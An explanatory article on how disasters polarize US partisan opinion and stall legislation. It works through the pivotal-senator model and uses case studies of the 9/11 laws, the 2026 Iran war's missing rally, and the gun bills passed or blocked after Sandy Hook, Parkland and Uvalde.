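# Partisan polarization of disaster responses and legislative gridlock

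## How disasters become party issues and why legislatures stall

Partisan polarization of disaster responses occurs when supporters of rival parties, or the politicians who represent them, end up further apart after a disaster than before it. Researchers have studied it mostly in the United States, where Democrats and Republicans hold nearly every seat in Congress and most bills need votes from both parties to become law. Not every disaster has this effect. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw Congress's attention, but DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) note in *During Disaster* that they seldom change policy.

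After either kind of event, Democrats and Republicans learn of the same harm at nearly the same time, but their opinions sometimes move apart. If events alone shaped opinion, both groups would move in the same direction, even from different starting points. Explaining the divergence therefore takes a theory of how people form opinions about events. Even when most people come to want a stricter law, the legislature may leave the old one in place, an outcome that depends on how it counts votes.

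### Measuring the gap

The partisan gap is the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who hold a given view. Partisan polarization is a widening of that gap, among voters or among politicians. If D0 and R0 are the shares before a disaster and D1 and R1 the shares after it, the change is

(D1 − R1) − (D0 − R0).

A disaster polarizes opinion when it widens the gap between the parties. A wide gap afterwards is not enough evidence by itself, since it may have been just as wide the week before. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans favor tighter rules for chemical plants, and then a plant explodes. If support moves to 75 percent among Democrats and 45 percent among Republicans, the gap has widened by 20 points, from 10 to 30. If support instead rises to 75 and 65 percent, the gap is still 10 points, even though many people in both parties changed their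 minds.

The formula's result can be positive or negative, so if Republicans start out more supportive of a measure, a positive result can mean that the parties have converged. Ceilings also affect the result, because support can barely rise in a party where 95 percent already favor a measure. People sometimes change their party label rather than their opinion, which shifts each party's level of support without any persuasion. Averages also hide differences within each party. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that some Democrats and Republicans have polarized over the past twenty years while others have not, and that those who polarized moved across whole areas of policy rather than on single issues.

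Affective polarization, by contrast, is dislike of the other party's supporters, whatever the issue. Two parties can detest each other even when they agree on flood defenses.

The subject of the survey question also matters. After a flood, people may disagree over facts (whether a warmer climate made the rain heavier), blame (the mayor who delayed the evacuation, or the federal agency that built the levee) or remedies (higher levees, or a ban on building near the river). A partisan gap on one of these need not appear on the others. *Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee 2026) describes a political crisis in which this happened. After Donald Trump tried to overturn the 2020 presidential election, members of both parties accepted that the 1887 law on counting electoral votes was defective, but they disagreed about whether state or federal courts should hear challenges and how much power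 governors should have. A disagreement of this kind is easier to settle than one over whether anything went wrong.

### From event to party issue

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in 1997 as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events only "potentially" focusing because nobody can predict how much attention one will get. Many disasters cause only a brief rise in coverage. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, argue that COVID-19 does not fit the definition because experts had expected a pandemic and its harms spread slowly and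 everywhere.

Attention to a disaster gives advocates a brief opening. In 1972, Anthony Downs described how alarm usually rises quickly, then interest fades as the costs of possible solutions become clear. Research on floods suggests that governments rarely act after one event but do act after several. On issues that already divide people, attention can even hinder change, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to crowd out the other side's. A disaster can therefore put an issue on Congress's agenda without producing agreement about it.

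Much of what people think depends on elite cues, which are signals from party leaders or other prominent figures that tell supporters which position is theirs. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) is the standard account of these cues. People who follow politics closely hear more messages from politicians and commentators, but they also know enough to recognize and reject those that clash with their party loyalties. When polled, they answer from whichever of the messages they have accepted come to mind. Researchers can test this account with survey data. If leaders of both parties send the same message, the opinions of attentive Democrats and Republicans should shift in the same direction. If the leaders split, attentive partisans should diverge the most, while people who barely follow the news should hardly change their views.

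Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly to see whether their policy views or their choice of politician changed first. When a policy became prominent, voters rarely switched to the politician who agreed with them. More often, they adopted the view of the politician they already supported. Lenz also found that voters judge politicians on performance, so the same voter may punish a governor for a slow rescue and still take an opinion on building codes from a party leader. Daniel Hopkins's *Stable Condition* (2023), however, argues that elites had little influence on Americans' attitudes to health care, a subject people know from their own experience.

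Motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one already favors, helps explain why news of a disaster does not bring the parties back together. In experiments on gun control and affirmative action, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave people arguments from both sides. Participants rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger and spent their effort looking for flaws in the rest, and many came away with more extreme views. Researchers dispute how far this goes. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three survey experiments to look for such a backlash and found none, even under conditions that should have favored it. It is safer to say that people discount unwelcome evidence but do not usually move further against it. Opinion will therefore probably move in opposite directions after a disaster only if the two parties' supporters hear different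 messages about it.

Issue ownership, the public's tendency to trust one party more than the other on an issue, gives politicians a reason to send different messages about the same disaster. A party gains when voters think about the issues on which they trust it. If a factory fire could be described as a failure of regulation or of immigration enforcement, each party has an incentive to promote the description that draws attention to its own issue. Once people associate a description with one party, accepting it can feel to the other side like conceding the argument.

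The president gives the strongest cue. Frances Lee, a political scientist who studies Congress, examined Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 in *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) and found the parties systematically further apart on items from the president's agenda, even after controlling for the content of the issue. Lee argues that because the president is a party's most visible member, a presidential success helps that party's members of Congress, while the other party gains little and may be hurt by it at the next election. Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010) reported that about 39 percent of issues on which the parties had no clear positions beforehand ended in party-line Senate votes, and that the figure rose to 56 percent when the president took a position.

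Presidents may choose issues that were already likely to divide the parties, so their involvement may not account for all of those 17 points. Still, the finding points to a problem after a disaster. A president can hardly stay silent, and at first may benefit from a rally effect, the short-lived rise in a leader's support after a crisis such as the September 11 attacks. But the votes in Lee's study were on proposals, so the risk of dividing the parties begins when the president goes beyond offering condolences and backs a particular remedy.

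Presidents also have reasons to divide people. Noble (2025), in *Presidential negative partisanship*, collected 27,663 presidential speeches from 1933 to early 2024, counted references to the opposing party and used a language model to score their tone. Presidents mentioned the other party more when control of Congress was closely contested, when the other party held part of it, and as elections approached. In surveys of the same people between 2012 and 2017, the president's supporters approved less of the other party as this rhetoric increased. Noble interprets this as presidents campaigning for the next Congress when they expect to lose in the current one. When a disaster happens in such a period, people hear the president's message about it alongside rhetoric that encourages dislike of the other party.

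### The pivotal senator

Legislative gridlock is the failure to change a law although a majority wants it changed. Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) gives the best-known explanation and argues that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. The deciding vote is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority.

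The filibuster is the Senate practice by which most bills need 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote. If senators are lined up from the one who wants the strictest law to the one who wants the most lenient, a bill that tightens the law has to win the 60 strictest. The sixtieth, called the pivotal senator, therefore decides whether it can pass. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override, and the pivot moves to the sixty-seventh senator. *Revolving Gridlock* describes how Senator John Chafee, in this pivotal position, was courted from all sides in a fight over the minimum wage before the 1988 election, when Democratic leaders pushed a bill to raise it by $1.20. The effort stalled, and Congress had to take the issue up again in the next presidency.

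The model places every possible law on a scale of strictness from 0 to 100 and assumes that each senator prefers whichever option is closer to his or her ideal point. In a simple example, the present law is at q = 30, and the pivotal senator's ideal point is p = 30. The party that favors stricter laws has 53 seats, and the senator in the middle of the chamber wants a law at 50, so a majority wants a stricter one.

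A stricter bill b gets the pivotal senator's vote only if b is closer to p than q is. When p is at or above q, that means b − p must be smaller than p − q, or

b < 2p − q.

With p and q both at 30, the limit is 2 × 30 − 30 = 30. No bill is both stricter than 30 and below 30, so the law stays where it is, and gridlock occurs without a disaster or recent polarization.

Now a disaster moves every senator up by 10. The pivotal senator is at 40, so the limit becomes 2 × 40 − 30 = 50, and any bill between 30 and 50 can pass. The middle senator now wants 60 and will have to settle for something just under 50, but the law can become much stricter.

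Suppose instead that the disaster moves the stricter party up by 15 and the pivotal senator's party down by 5. The pivotal senator is now at 25, so the limit is 2 × 25 − 30 = 20. That is below the present law, so nothing stricter can pass, even though the average senator has moved up by 5.6 points (53 members up 15 and 47 down 5). A weaker law cannot pass either, because it would need 60 votes and the party that has just become stricter would block it.

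| Movement after the disaster | Pivotal senator | Stricter bills that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | None |
| Everyone up 10 | 40 | Between 30 and 50 |
| Stricter party up 15, pivotal senator's party up 5 | 35 | Between 30 and 40 |
| Stricter party up 15, pivotal senator's party down 5 | 25 | None |

In the third row, the parties have moved 10 points further apart, which counts as polarization by any definition, yet Congress can still pass a stricter law. Whether a law passes depends on the position of one pivotal senator, so a wider gap between the parties matters only to the extent that it holds that senator back. Each point by which the pivotal senator rises adds two points to the limit.

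Disagreement over facts affects q, the position of the present law. If the disaster persuades the pivotal senator that the law protects people only as well as a law at 20 was supposed to, q falls from 30 to 20. The limit then rises to 2 × 30 − 20 = 40, even though the senator wants the same level of protection as before. A finding by inspectors that a rule failed can therefore help a bill as much as a shift in values. If the senator's party insists that the rule worked and somebody ignored it, q stays at 30.

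### Laws that pass anyway

By one common measure, partisanship in Congress reached a record high in 2025. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) found that a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other in 85.3 percent of recorded votes that year, above the previous record of 74.6 percent in 2023. In 1970, the share was 27 percent in the House and 35 percent in the Senate, according to Brookings' *Party Unity Votes in Congress, 1953-2022* (2024). But Roll Call warns that procedural votes inflate the 2025 figure. Of the 577 party-line votes that Senate Republicans won that year, 338 were on nominations rather than bills.

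Curry and Lee report, however, that over the past fifty years the average bill that became law passed with 77 votes in the Senate and 78 percent of the House, with little change as polarization grew. They also followed 312 priorities that majority parties announced between 1985 and 2024. Congress passed a law on 152 of them, and the majority pushed the law through without real concessions to the minority in only 14 percent of those cases. They list seven such "steamrolls" since 2009, most recently the tax and spending act of 2025. Six of the seven relied on special procedures that avoid the filibuster. The main one, budget reconciliation, covers taxes and spending, so it can fund disaster relief but is poorly suited to passing a safety rule.

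These numbers are good evidence that Congress still legislates. They are weaker evidence against gridlock, because a count of laws leaves out the bills that died, and 160 of the 312 priorities produced no law. Krehbiel would also expect bipartisan passage, because a bill usually needs votes from both parties to become law. Winning those votes can require large concessions. In 54 percent of the successes that Curry and Lee studied, the majority began with a partisan proposal and then backed down on the contentious parts. A disaster law may pass by a wide margin because its sponsors have already removed whatever the pivotal senator disliked.

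Curry and Lee do disagree with Krehbiel about placing policy choices on a single line, where every gain for one side is a loss for the other. Negotiators can change what a bill is about. In March 2020 they expanded the first large pandemic relief bill from $1 trillion to $2.2 trillion by adding Democratic priorities to Republican ones. On the electoral count law, they limited the talks to the defects of the old act and left out the wider fight over voting rights. The reform passed in December 2022. Both approaches worked because neither party had made opposition to the whole subject a test of loyalty, a condition that Krehbiel's model cannot represent.

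Polarization is one of several possible causes when a legislature does nothing after a disaster. Chafetz (2013) argues in *The Phenomenology of Gridlock* that gridlock is merely the absence of action, and that scholars should explain why laws ever pass. This view is useful because sometimes no majority wanted a new law. When a majority did want one, as in the failed 2013 Senate vote on background checks for gun buyers, the 60-vote rule is part of the cause regardless of what the parties think of each other. Polarization is also a cause only if the pivotal senator would have voted yes had the parties not moved apart.

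Other bills fail for reasons that have little to do with public opinion. The House and Senate may fight over which of them should lead, as they did for months over the electoral count law, or attention may fade before anyone has drafted a text. LegBranch's *The Senate is gridlocked but not for the reason you might think* blames senators who will not make the effort needed to win a floor fight. A party may also prefer to keep a grievance alive rather than pass a law that addresses it. In February 2024, as Noble recounts, a bipartisan group of senators published a border security bill of the kind Republicans had demanded in return for aid to Ukraine. Trump opposed it, one House Republican refused to help Democrats in an election year, and the party rejected the bill.

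## The September 11 attacks: public unity and fast legislation

On September 11, 2001, members of the Islamist group al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Over the next ten weeks, Congress authorized a war, bailed out the airlines, widened the government's surveillance powers and put airport security under federal control. Majorities of both parties voted for each measure.

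Public opinion moved even faster. Gallup measured President George W. Bush's approval at 51 percent just before the attacks and 86 percent a few days after them, a 35-point rise that was the largest the firm had ever measured. Moore's *Bush Job Approval Highest in Gallup History* reported that approval reached 90 percent in a poll on September 21 and 22, the highest for any president in six decades of polling. Bush's approval was still 68 percent in November 2002.

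An approval rating of 90 percent leaves little room for a partisan gap. About a third of American adults called themselves Democrats at the time, so even if everyone who withheld approval had been a Democrat, roughly 70 percent of Democrats would still have approved of a Republican president whom most of them had voted against ten months earlier.

### Four laws in ten weeks

| Law | Senate | House | Signed |
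|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | 98–0 | 420–1 | September 18, 2001 |
| Airline rescue | 96–1 | 356–54 | September 22, 2001 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 98–1 | 357–66 | October 26, 2001 |
| Aviation and Transportation Security Act | Voice vote | 410–9 | November 19, 2001 |

Both chambers passed the authorization of force on September 14. It let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those who had carried out or aided the attacks, and against anyone who harbored them. No committee examined it. Party leaders negotiated the text directly with the White House and narrowed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007). The White House draft would also have let the president act to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression", with no time limit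 and no need to return to Congress, but key legislators refused. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that he also rejected a request the administration made minutes before the vote to extend the authority to force inside the United States. But the House rejected a motion to require the president to report on his use of the authority every 60 days.

Aid for the airlines took a week longer. House leaders withdrew a first version of the rescue after last-minute objections. The version that passed on September 21 doubled the cash from $2.5 billion to $5 billion but cut the loans and guarantees from $12.5 billion to $10 billion (Eno Center for Transportation, 2001). That evening the House voted down a Democratic motion that would have required airlines to give laid-off employees 18 months of health insurance (Gutt, *House Voting on the Airline Bailout Bill 21 September 2001*).

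The USA PATRIOT Act, which gave police and intelligence agencies wider powers to wiretap, search and collect records, became law 45 days after the attacks. The House passed an early version by 337–79 on October 12. It took up the final bill on October 24 by suspending its rules, a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. The Senate passed the bill the next day, also under a time limit on debate. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 313* lists 49 Republicans, 48 Democrats and one independent in favor, and one Democrat against. In the House, 66 members, most of them Democrats, voted against the bill, whereas only one had opposed the use of force.

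In Krehbiel's model, the attacks moved nearly every senator, including the pivotal senator, toward stricter laws. This shift explains why bills could pass, but not why voters and politicians in both parties moved in the same direction.

### Why the public rallied

Political scientists disagree about what produces a rally effect. John Mueller's *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) treats it as a patriotic reflex, triggered only by a specific, dramatic international event that directly involves the United States and its president. Mueller's list of such events included sudden military interventions and meetings with Soviet leaders, but not terrorism.

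Richard Brody attributes rallies mainly to the opposition's silence. At the start of a crisis the government holds most of the information, so opposition leaders avoid criticizing it. Journalists then have little dissent to report, and the public takes the silence as a sign that the president is doing well. If Brody is right, a rally should fade once the opposition starts criticizing the president. Marc Hetherington and Michael Nelson, who studied the 2001 rally, argue instead that opposition politicians keep quiet because they can see that the public already backs the president.

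September 2001 fits all of these accounts. The attacks stirred patriotic feeling, and within a day dozens of members of both parties had stood together on the Capitol steps. Cases in which only one of the supposed causes was present provide more useful evidence. After an American extremist bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, killing 168 people, Republican leaders in Congress did not criticize President Bill Clinton, yet his approval rose by only a few points. Silence alone, then, does not produce a large rally. Matthew Baum reached a similar conclusion about foreign crises in 2002, finding that opposition support may be necessary for a rally but is not sufficient. Baum and Tim Groeling later argued that politicians do not really suspend their partisan attacks in a crisis, which would contradict Brody's premise.

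Polls on blame also suggest that people were not simply judging performance. Gallup found that about a third of Americans partly blamed the Bush administration for the attacks while 90 percent approved of the president, so at least a fifth of the public must have held both views. Some of them may have approved only of Bush's conduct since the attacks, but a wish to support the president is a simpler explanation.

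The patriotic account also has a problem, because many events that should trigger a patriotic rally do not. Nägel, Nivette and Czymara tested the idea on jihadist attacks in Europe and stated their finding in the title, *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders*. Morris (2026) finds that only a handful of conflicts since the Second World War clearly raised a president's approval. Patriotic feeling probably explains much of the size of the 2001 rally, but it does not predict which crises will produce one.

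### How opposition parties react to terrorism

*Rallying Around the Flag* (Chowanietz, 2007) examines whether politicians themselves unite behind the government after terrorist attacks. It covers 181 attacks since 1990 in France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, excluding those that killed nobody and injured fewer than six people. Chowanietz read one national newspaper per country and counted an attack as having produced a rally if five days passed without the paper carrying any criticism of the government from the main opposition parties.

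The newspapers reported 141 of the attacks, and 119 of those (84 percent) led to rallies. The share was 93 percent in the United States, 79 percent in Spain and 78 percent in France. Deadlier attacks seemed to bring the parties together more often. Of the 14 that killed three or more people, 13 (93 percent) led to a rally, compared with 80 percent of the less deadly ones that made the news. With so few deadly attacks, that difference could be due to chance.

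The number of attacks a government had already faced had a clearer effect. Opposition parties held back after all 36 reported attacks that were among a government's first three, after 84 percent of fourth and fifth attacks, and after 70 percent of later ones. In a statistical model that controlled for the death toll and the type of group responsible, a rally was about 22 percentage points more likely after one of a government's first five attacks than after a later one. Spain's two main parties had a pact to present a united front against terrorism from December 2000 to March 2004, which raised the likelihood of a rally by 23 points.

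These rates probably overstate unity, since an opposition party that ignored a minor attack counts as having rallied. Before September 2001, opposition leaders in Congress had refrained from criticizing the president after the American attacks in the data, but they had never openly declared support for him. In an earlier case, when a bomb on Wall Street killed 34 people in 1920, presidential candidates Warren Harding and James Cox ignored it and went on attacking each other. The opposition's public embrace of Bush was therefore unusual even among American responses to terrorism. The finding on repetition is more useful for other disasters, because it suggests that an opposition will excuse a government for the first few and then start to hold it responsible.

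### Where unity ended

In 2001 the parties divided when a proposed remedy revived a disagreement from before the attacks. The Senate voted 100–0 on October 11 for an airport security bill that would strengthen cockpit doors, add air marshals and replace the airlines' low-paid contractors with federal employees to screen passengers and bags. House Republican leaders and the White House accepted nearly all of it but objected to the new federal workforce. The same day, Senate Republicans blocked $1.9 billion in aid for more than 140,000 laid-off aviation workers. Daschle complained that "this is the first time we've said no to any of the victims", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aviation Security Bill Clears U.S. Senate*.

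Three weeks later the House rejected the Senate bill by 218–214, with only eight Republicans supporting it and six Democrats opposing it (Abrams, 2001, *House OKs aviation security bill*). John Mica, a Florida Republican, did not want to create a vast new bureaucracy, and Republicans argued that hiring and training its staff would leave airports exposed for years. Democrats replied that private screening had already failed and that the job belonged to law enforcement. House Democratic leader Dick Gephardt asked whether Republicans would also like to contract out the Marines. Bush telephoned undecided members on the day of the vote.

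Both parties needed to pass a law before going home, and they settled within about two weeks. The government would employ some 28,000 screeners for three years, after which airports could go back to private companies, according to PBS (2001). The House approved the compromise by 410–9, though it had split almost evenly along party lines two weeks earlier.

Creating the Department of Homeland Security followed a similar course but took longer and did more damage to relations between the parties. Senate Democrats had proposed a department first, and Bush opposed the idea until June 2002. Both parties then wanted to merge 22 agencies with about 170,000 employees, but they disagreed over whether the president could suspend those employees' union rights for national security reasons, and over how freely managers could hire, fire and transfer them. Democrats had a strong reason to resist because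 unions were among their closest allies. The bill stalled in the Senate during the midterm campaign, and in September Bush said that the Senate was "not interested in the security of the American people".

Republican candidates repeated the charge. In Georgia, Saxby Chambliss ran a television advertisement that showed Osama bin Laden and Saddam Hussein and then attacked Senator Max Cleland's votes on the department. Cleland, a Democrat who had lost three limbs in the Vietnam War, favored creating the department but wanted to protect the unions. He lost, and Republicans gained seats in the House and won control of the Senate, although a president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections. It is hard to say how much the union dispute contributed, since Bush was still popular and Georgia was already moving toward the Republicans. Democrats in Congress nevertheless gave way, and two weeks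 after the election the Senate passed the bill 90–9, largely on Bush's terms.

Voters trusted Republicans more on national security, an example of issue ownership, so Republicans gained by presenting a dispute over employment rules as one over safety. The argument was effective because the rally had made Bush popular.

### Speed and expiry dates

Congress passed most of these laws before anyone had properly investigated the attacks. It did not create the 9/11 Commission, whose report led to the intelligence reform of 2004, until November 2002. Critics object to this haste most often in the case of the PATRIOT Act, which amended hundreds of passages in existing law. The Cato Institute quotes a *Washington Post* report from the time that members of both parties "had no idea what they were voting on" and feared the bill went too far, but voted for it anyway.

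Defenders point to the act's sunset clauses, under which sixteen of its surveillance provisions would expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, explains that such clauses change what happens when Congress does nothing. A permanent power continues unless Congress repeals it, which takes two-thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes the repeal. A temporary power expires unless both chambers vote to renew it, so a majority in either chamber can end it, as can 41 senators with a filibuster. The executive therefore has to persuade Congress to renew the power.

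Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that this rarely works. The sense of emergency may not have passed by the expiry date, and the president has more influence over counterterrorism policy than sunset clauses allow for. Berman adds that legislators who worry about a bill feel able to vote for it because it is temporary, and so help to pass a law that later becomes permanent. Lauenroth answers that a law may be both temporary and excessive without the expiry date causing the excess. The Senate passed the PATRIOT Act 98–1, which suggests that it would have done so with or without expiry dates, though it might have insisted on narrower powers.

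The record of renewals offers some support to each side. *Sunrise, Sunset* (Walker, 2003) reports that Republicans led by Senator Orrin Hatch tried to repeal the expiry dates as early as 2003. In December 2005 most Senate Democrats and a few Republicans used a filibuster to hold up renewal, but three months later Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. It extended one of the remaining two, on access to business records, again in 2011. Despite two rounds of renewal, the public did not learn that the National Security Agency was using that provision to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk until the contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents in 2013.

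Once people knew about the bulk collection program, the expiry date mattered a great deal. In 2015 the Senate failed to pass a simple extension. Doing nothing now favored the program's critics in both parties, as The Hill's *A beautiful sunset (provision) for NSA surveillance* observed. In June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection after a six-month transition. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets* argues that without the deadline the dispute would have dragged on and the program might have survived. The authorization of force, by contrast, has no expiry date. President Barack Obama relied on it in 2014 to fight the Islamic State, and Congress neither updated nor replaced it. Sunset clauses force Congress to vote, but whether members examine what they are voting on depends on what they have been able to find out.

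Surveillance has not become a consistently partisan issue either. Most opponents in 2005 were Democrats, but Republicans cast 30 of the 32 Senate votes against the 2015 law, some because they thought it restricted surveillance too much and others because they thought it restricted it too little. In April 2024 Congress debated renewing Section 702, a 2008 power to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The FBI's misuse of the power had alarmed members of both parties, and Donald Trump urged Republicans to kill the law. A House amendment to require warrants for searches about Americans badly split both parties and failed on a 212–212 tie. Congress renewed the power for two years, a few hours after it expired.

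### No rally for the war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Sudden military intervention is the first kind of event on Mueller's list, and Trump had far more room to gain approval than Bush had in 2001. Yet his average approval fell from 41 percent just before the war to 39 percent on April 7, when the two sides announced a ceasefire, according to Ramsay and Gallagher (2026), in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*. RealClearPolling's *How Trump's Approval Stacks Up Against Modern Wartime Presidents* (2026) also recorded a fall, from 43.5 to about 40.9 percent. In the 1991 Gulf War, approval of the elder George Bush rose from 64 to 82 percent within days.

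Approval of a president reflects many things besides a war, so Ramsay and Gallagher also checked polls about the war itself for a rally that the approval ratings might have hidden, and found none. Support was highest in the first days, when respondents to a Fox News poll split 50–50 and 41 percent in a CNN poll were in favor. By late March it was in the 30s in most polls, and on April 20 it was 31 percent in a YouGov poll. In another April poll, 89 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans opposed the war.

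The Washington Times (2026) listed possible reasons, including mixed messages from the White House, fear of higher gasoline prices, weariness after two decades in Afghanistan and the belief that Iran posed no imminent threat. Gasoline prices cannot be the main one, because most people in CNN's poll already disapproved on the war's first weekend. Brody's theory does not fit perfectly either. Leading Democrats demanded a vote in Congress but said little about what they would do differently on Iran. Many Americans seem to have needed no cue beyond Trump's name. When AP-NORC asked how much people trusted Trump on nuclear weapons, military force and dealing with adversaries, the results differed by only a point or two, which suggests that respondents were giving their general opinion of him.

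The same fixed opinions kept Trump's approval from collapsing. AP-NORC's *Trump's overall approval rating is steady* (2026) found 37 percent approval in June, compared with 36 percent in early February. Opinions that barely respond to events also make a large rally unlikely, and Trump's approval rose only slightly in the first weeks of COVID-19 in 2020.

The Iran conflict does not show that rallies are over, because Iran had not attacked American soil. Cassier (2026), in *The myth of rally round the flag*, calls the conflict a war of choice. The closer comparison is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, also a war of choice. Cassier notes that Americans were much less divided over that invasion at the time. The change since then suggests that presidents can no longer count on support from the other party's voters when they start a war. Nobody has tested how those voters would respond to another surprise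 attack on an American city.

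## Mass shootings in the United States

Like the September 11 attacks, a mass shooting is sudden and horrifies people in both parties. But Democrats and Republicans have fought over gun laws for decades, so most proposals after a shooting revive that dispute. Australia and New Zealand each tightened their national gun laws after a single massacre. Congress has usually done nothing, and some states have responded by making guns easier to carry.

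Researchers usually count an event as a mass shooting if someone kills at least four people with a gun in a single attack unrelated to gangs or other crime. By one such definition there were 68 between 2011 and 2022, while looser definitions that include the wounded give more than 600 a year. These attacks accounted for about 0.13 percent of American gun deaths between 1989 and 2014, according to *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019).

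### Sandy Hook and the background-check vote

On December 14, 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. President Barack Obama responded with proposals centered on wider background checks. Licensed gun dealers already had to check whether the law barred a buyer from owning a gun, but private sellers did not. Senators Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, wrote an amendment to extend the checks to sales at gun shows and over the internet. It exempted other private sales made in person, according to The Washington Times (2013).

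On April 17, 2013, the Senate voted 54 to 46 for the background check amendment, six votes short of the 60 it needed. ProPublica lists 41 Republicans and five Democrats against it and four Republicans in favor. One of the five Democrats, Majority Leader Harry Reid, supported the amendment but switched his vote to no so that he could bring it up again, according to Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013). Even if all five Democrats had voted yes, the amendment would have had 59 votes and needed one more Republican.

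Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, said after voting against expanded background checks that he would never support an attempt to infringe the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker Opposes Expanded Background Checks*, 2013). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, said the proposal "would have criminalized certain private transfers of firearms between honest citizens" (quoted in Clabough, 2013). Its exemption for in-person sales met part of this objection, but private individuals who arranged a sale online would still have needed a check.

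The Senate voted on seven gun amendments that day and adopted none, although five had majorities (*Congressional Record*, *Daily Digest*, 2013).

| Amendment | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Tougher action against gun trafficking | 58 | 42 |
| Right to carry a concealed gun across state lines | 57 | 43 |
| Protection of veterans' gun rights | 56 | 44 |
| Manchin–Toomey background checks | 54 | 46 |
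| Republican alternative on records, mental illness and trafficking | 52 | 48 |
| Limits on large ammunition magazines | 46 | 54 |
| Ban on assault weapons | 40 | 60 |

The concealed-carry amendment, which would have loosened the law, won three more votes than background checks did. The 60-vote rule therefore blocked both looser and stricter gun laws, as Krehbiel's model predicts. Manchin and Toomey tried again in December 2015, after several more shootings. The Durango Herald reported that the NRA emailed its members asking them to lobby against every gun control amendment, and the proposal failed again.

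### Parkland and Florida's 2018 law

On February 14, 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Republicans held the governorship and both chambers of the state legislature. Just over three weeks later, Governor Rick Scott signed a law that raised the minimum age for buying a rifle from 18 to 21, extended a three-day waiting period from handguns to long guns, and banned bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. The law also let police ask a court for a risk protection order to take guns away from a dangerous person (WGBH, 2018). It allowed school districts to arm trained staff, though not most classroom teachers.

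The state senate passed the bill by 20–18 and the house by 67–50. Although the bill restricted guns, 57 of 76 house Republicans voted for it and 31 of 41 house Democrats voted against it, according to Politico figures cited by Athlon Outdoors. Those Democrats probably opposed it because it included a plan to arm school staff and lacked the ban on assault-style rifles that survivors had demanded. Student activists called the law "a baby step", while the NRA said it punished law-abiding gun owners (WINK News, 2018).

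Scott's support probably helped, because it showed Republican legislators that their own leader found restrictions acceptable after this shooting. WGBH described the signing as Scott's break with the NRA. The bill also combined restrictions with armed staff, which many Republicans wanted. But the voting rule mattered at least as much. The bill won 53 percent of the vote in the state senate and 57 percent in the house, about the same share as Manchin–Toomey won in Washington. If Florida had required 60 percent, the bill would have failed in both chambers.

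### Buffalo, Uvalde and the 2022 act

In May 2022 a gunman killed 10 Black people in Buffalo, New York, and 10 days later another killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Both gunmen were 18 and had used legally purchased rifles, according to CBS News. By June 12 a group of 20 senators, including 10 Republicans, had agreed on the outline of a bill. The Senate passed it on June 23 by 65–33, with 15 Republicans in favor, and the House passed it the next day by 234–193, with 14 Republicans in favor. President Joe Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act on June 25, a month after the Uvalde shooting.

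The act adds juvenile and mental health records to background checks for buyers under 21 and gives officials up to ten business days to complete these checks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act (P.L. 117-159)* (2022). The limit for other buyers is three days. The act also bars people convicted of abusing a dating partner from having guns, strengthens the law against gun trafficking and helps states pay for red flag laws, such as Florida's risk protection order law. Most of its $13 billion goes to mental health programs and schools.

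To pass the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, Democrats gave up a ban on assault weapons, a higher minimum age for buying rifles and background checks on all private sales. These concessions were probably decisive. The House had passed a separate bill requiring checks on nearly all private sales, but the same Senate never voted on it, even after the Uvalde shooting.

Senators said that their constituents were demanding action, but most of the 15 Republicans who voted yes had little to fear from voters in the short term. *Congress has just passed the most significant gun violence bill in decades* (Fram, 2022) notes that only two of them were up for reelection that fall, while four were retiring and eight would not face voters until 2026. Republicans who might run for president, including Ted Cruz of Texas, voted no. Cruz said the bill would "disarm law-abiding citizens rather than take serious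 measures to protect our children".

### Federal reversals since 2025

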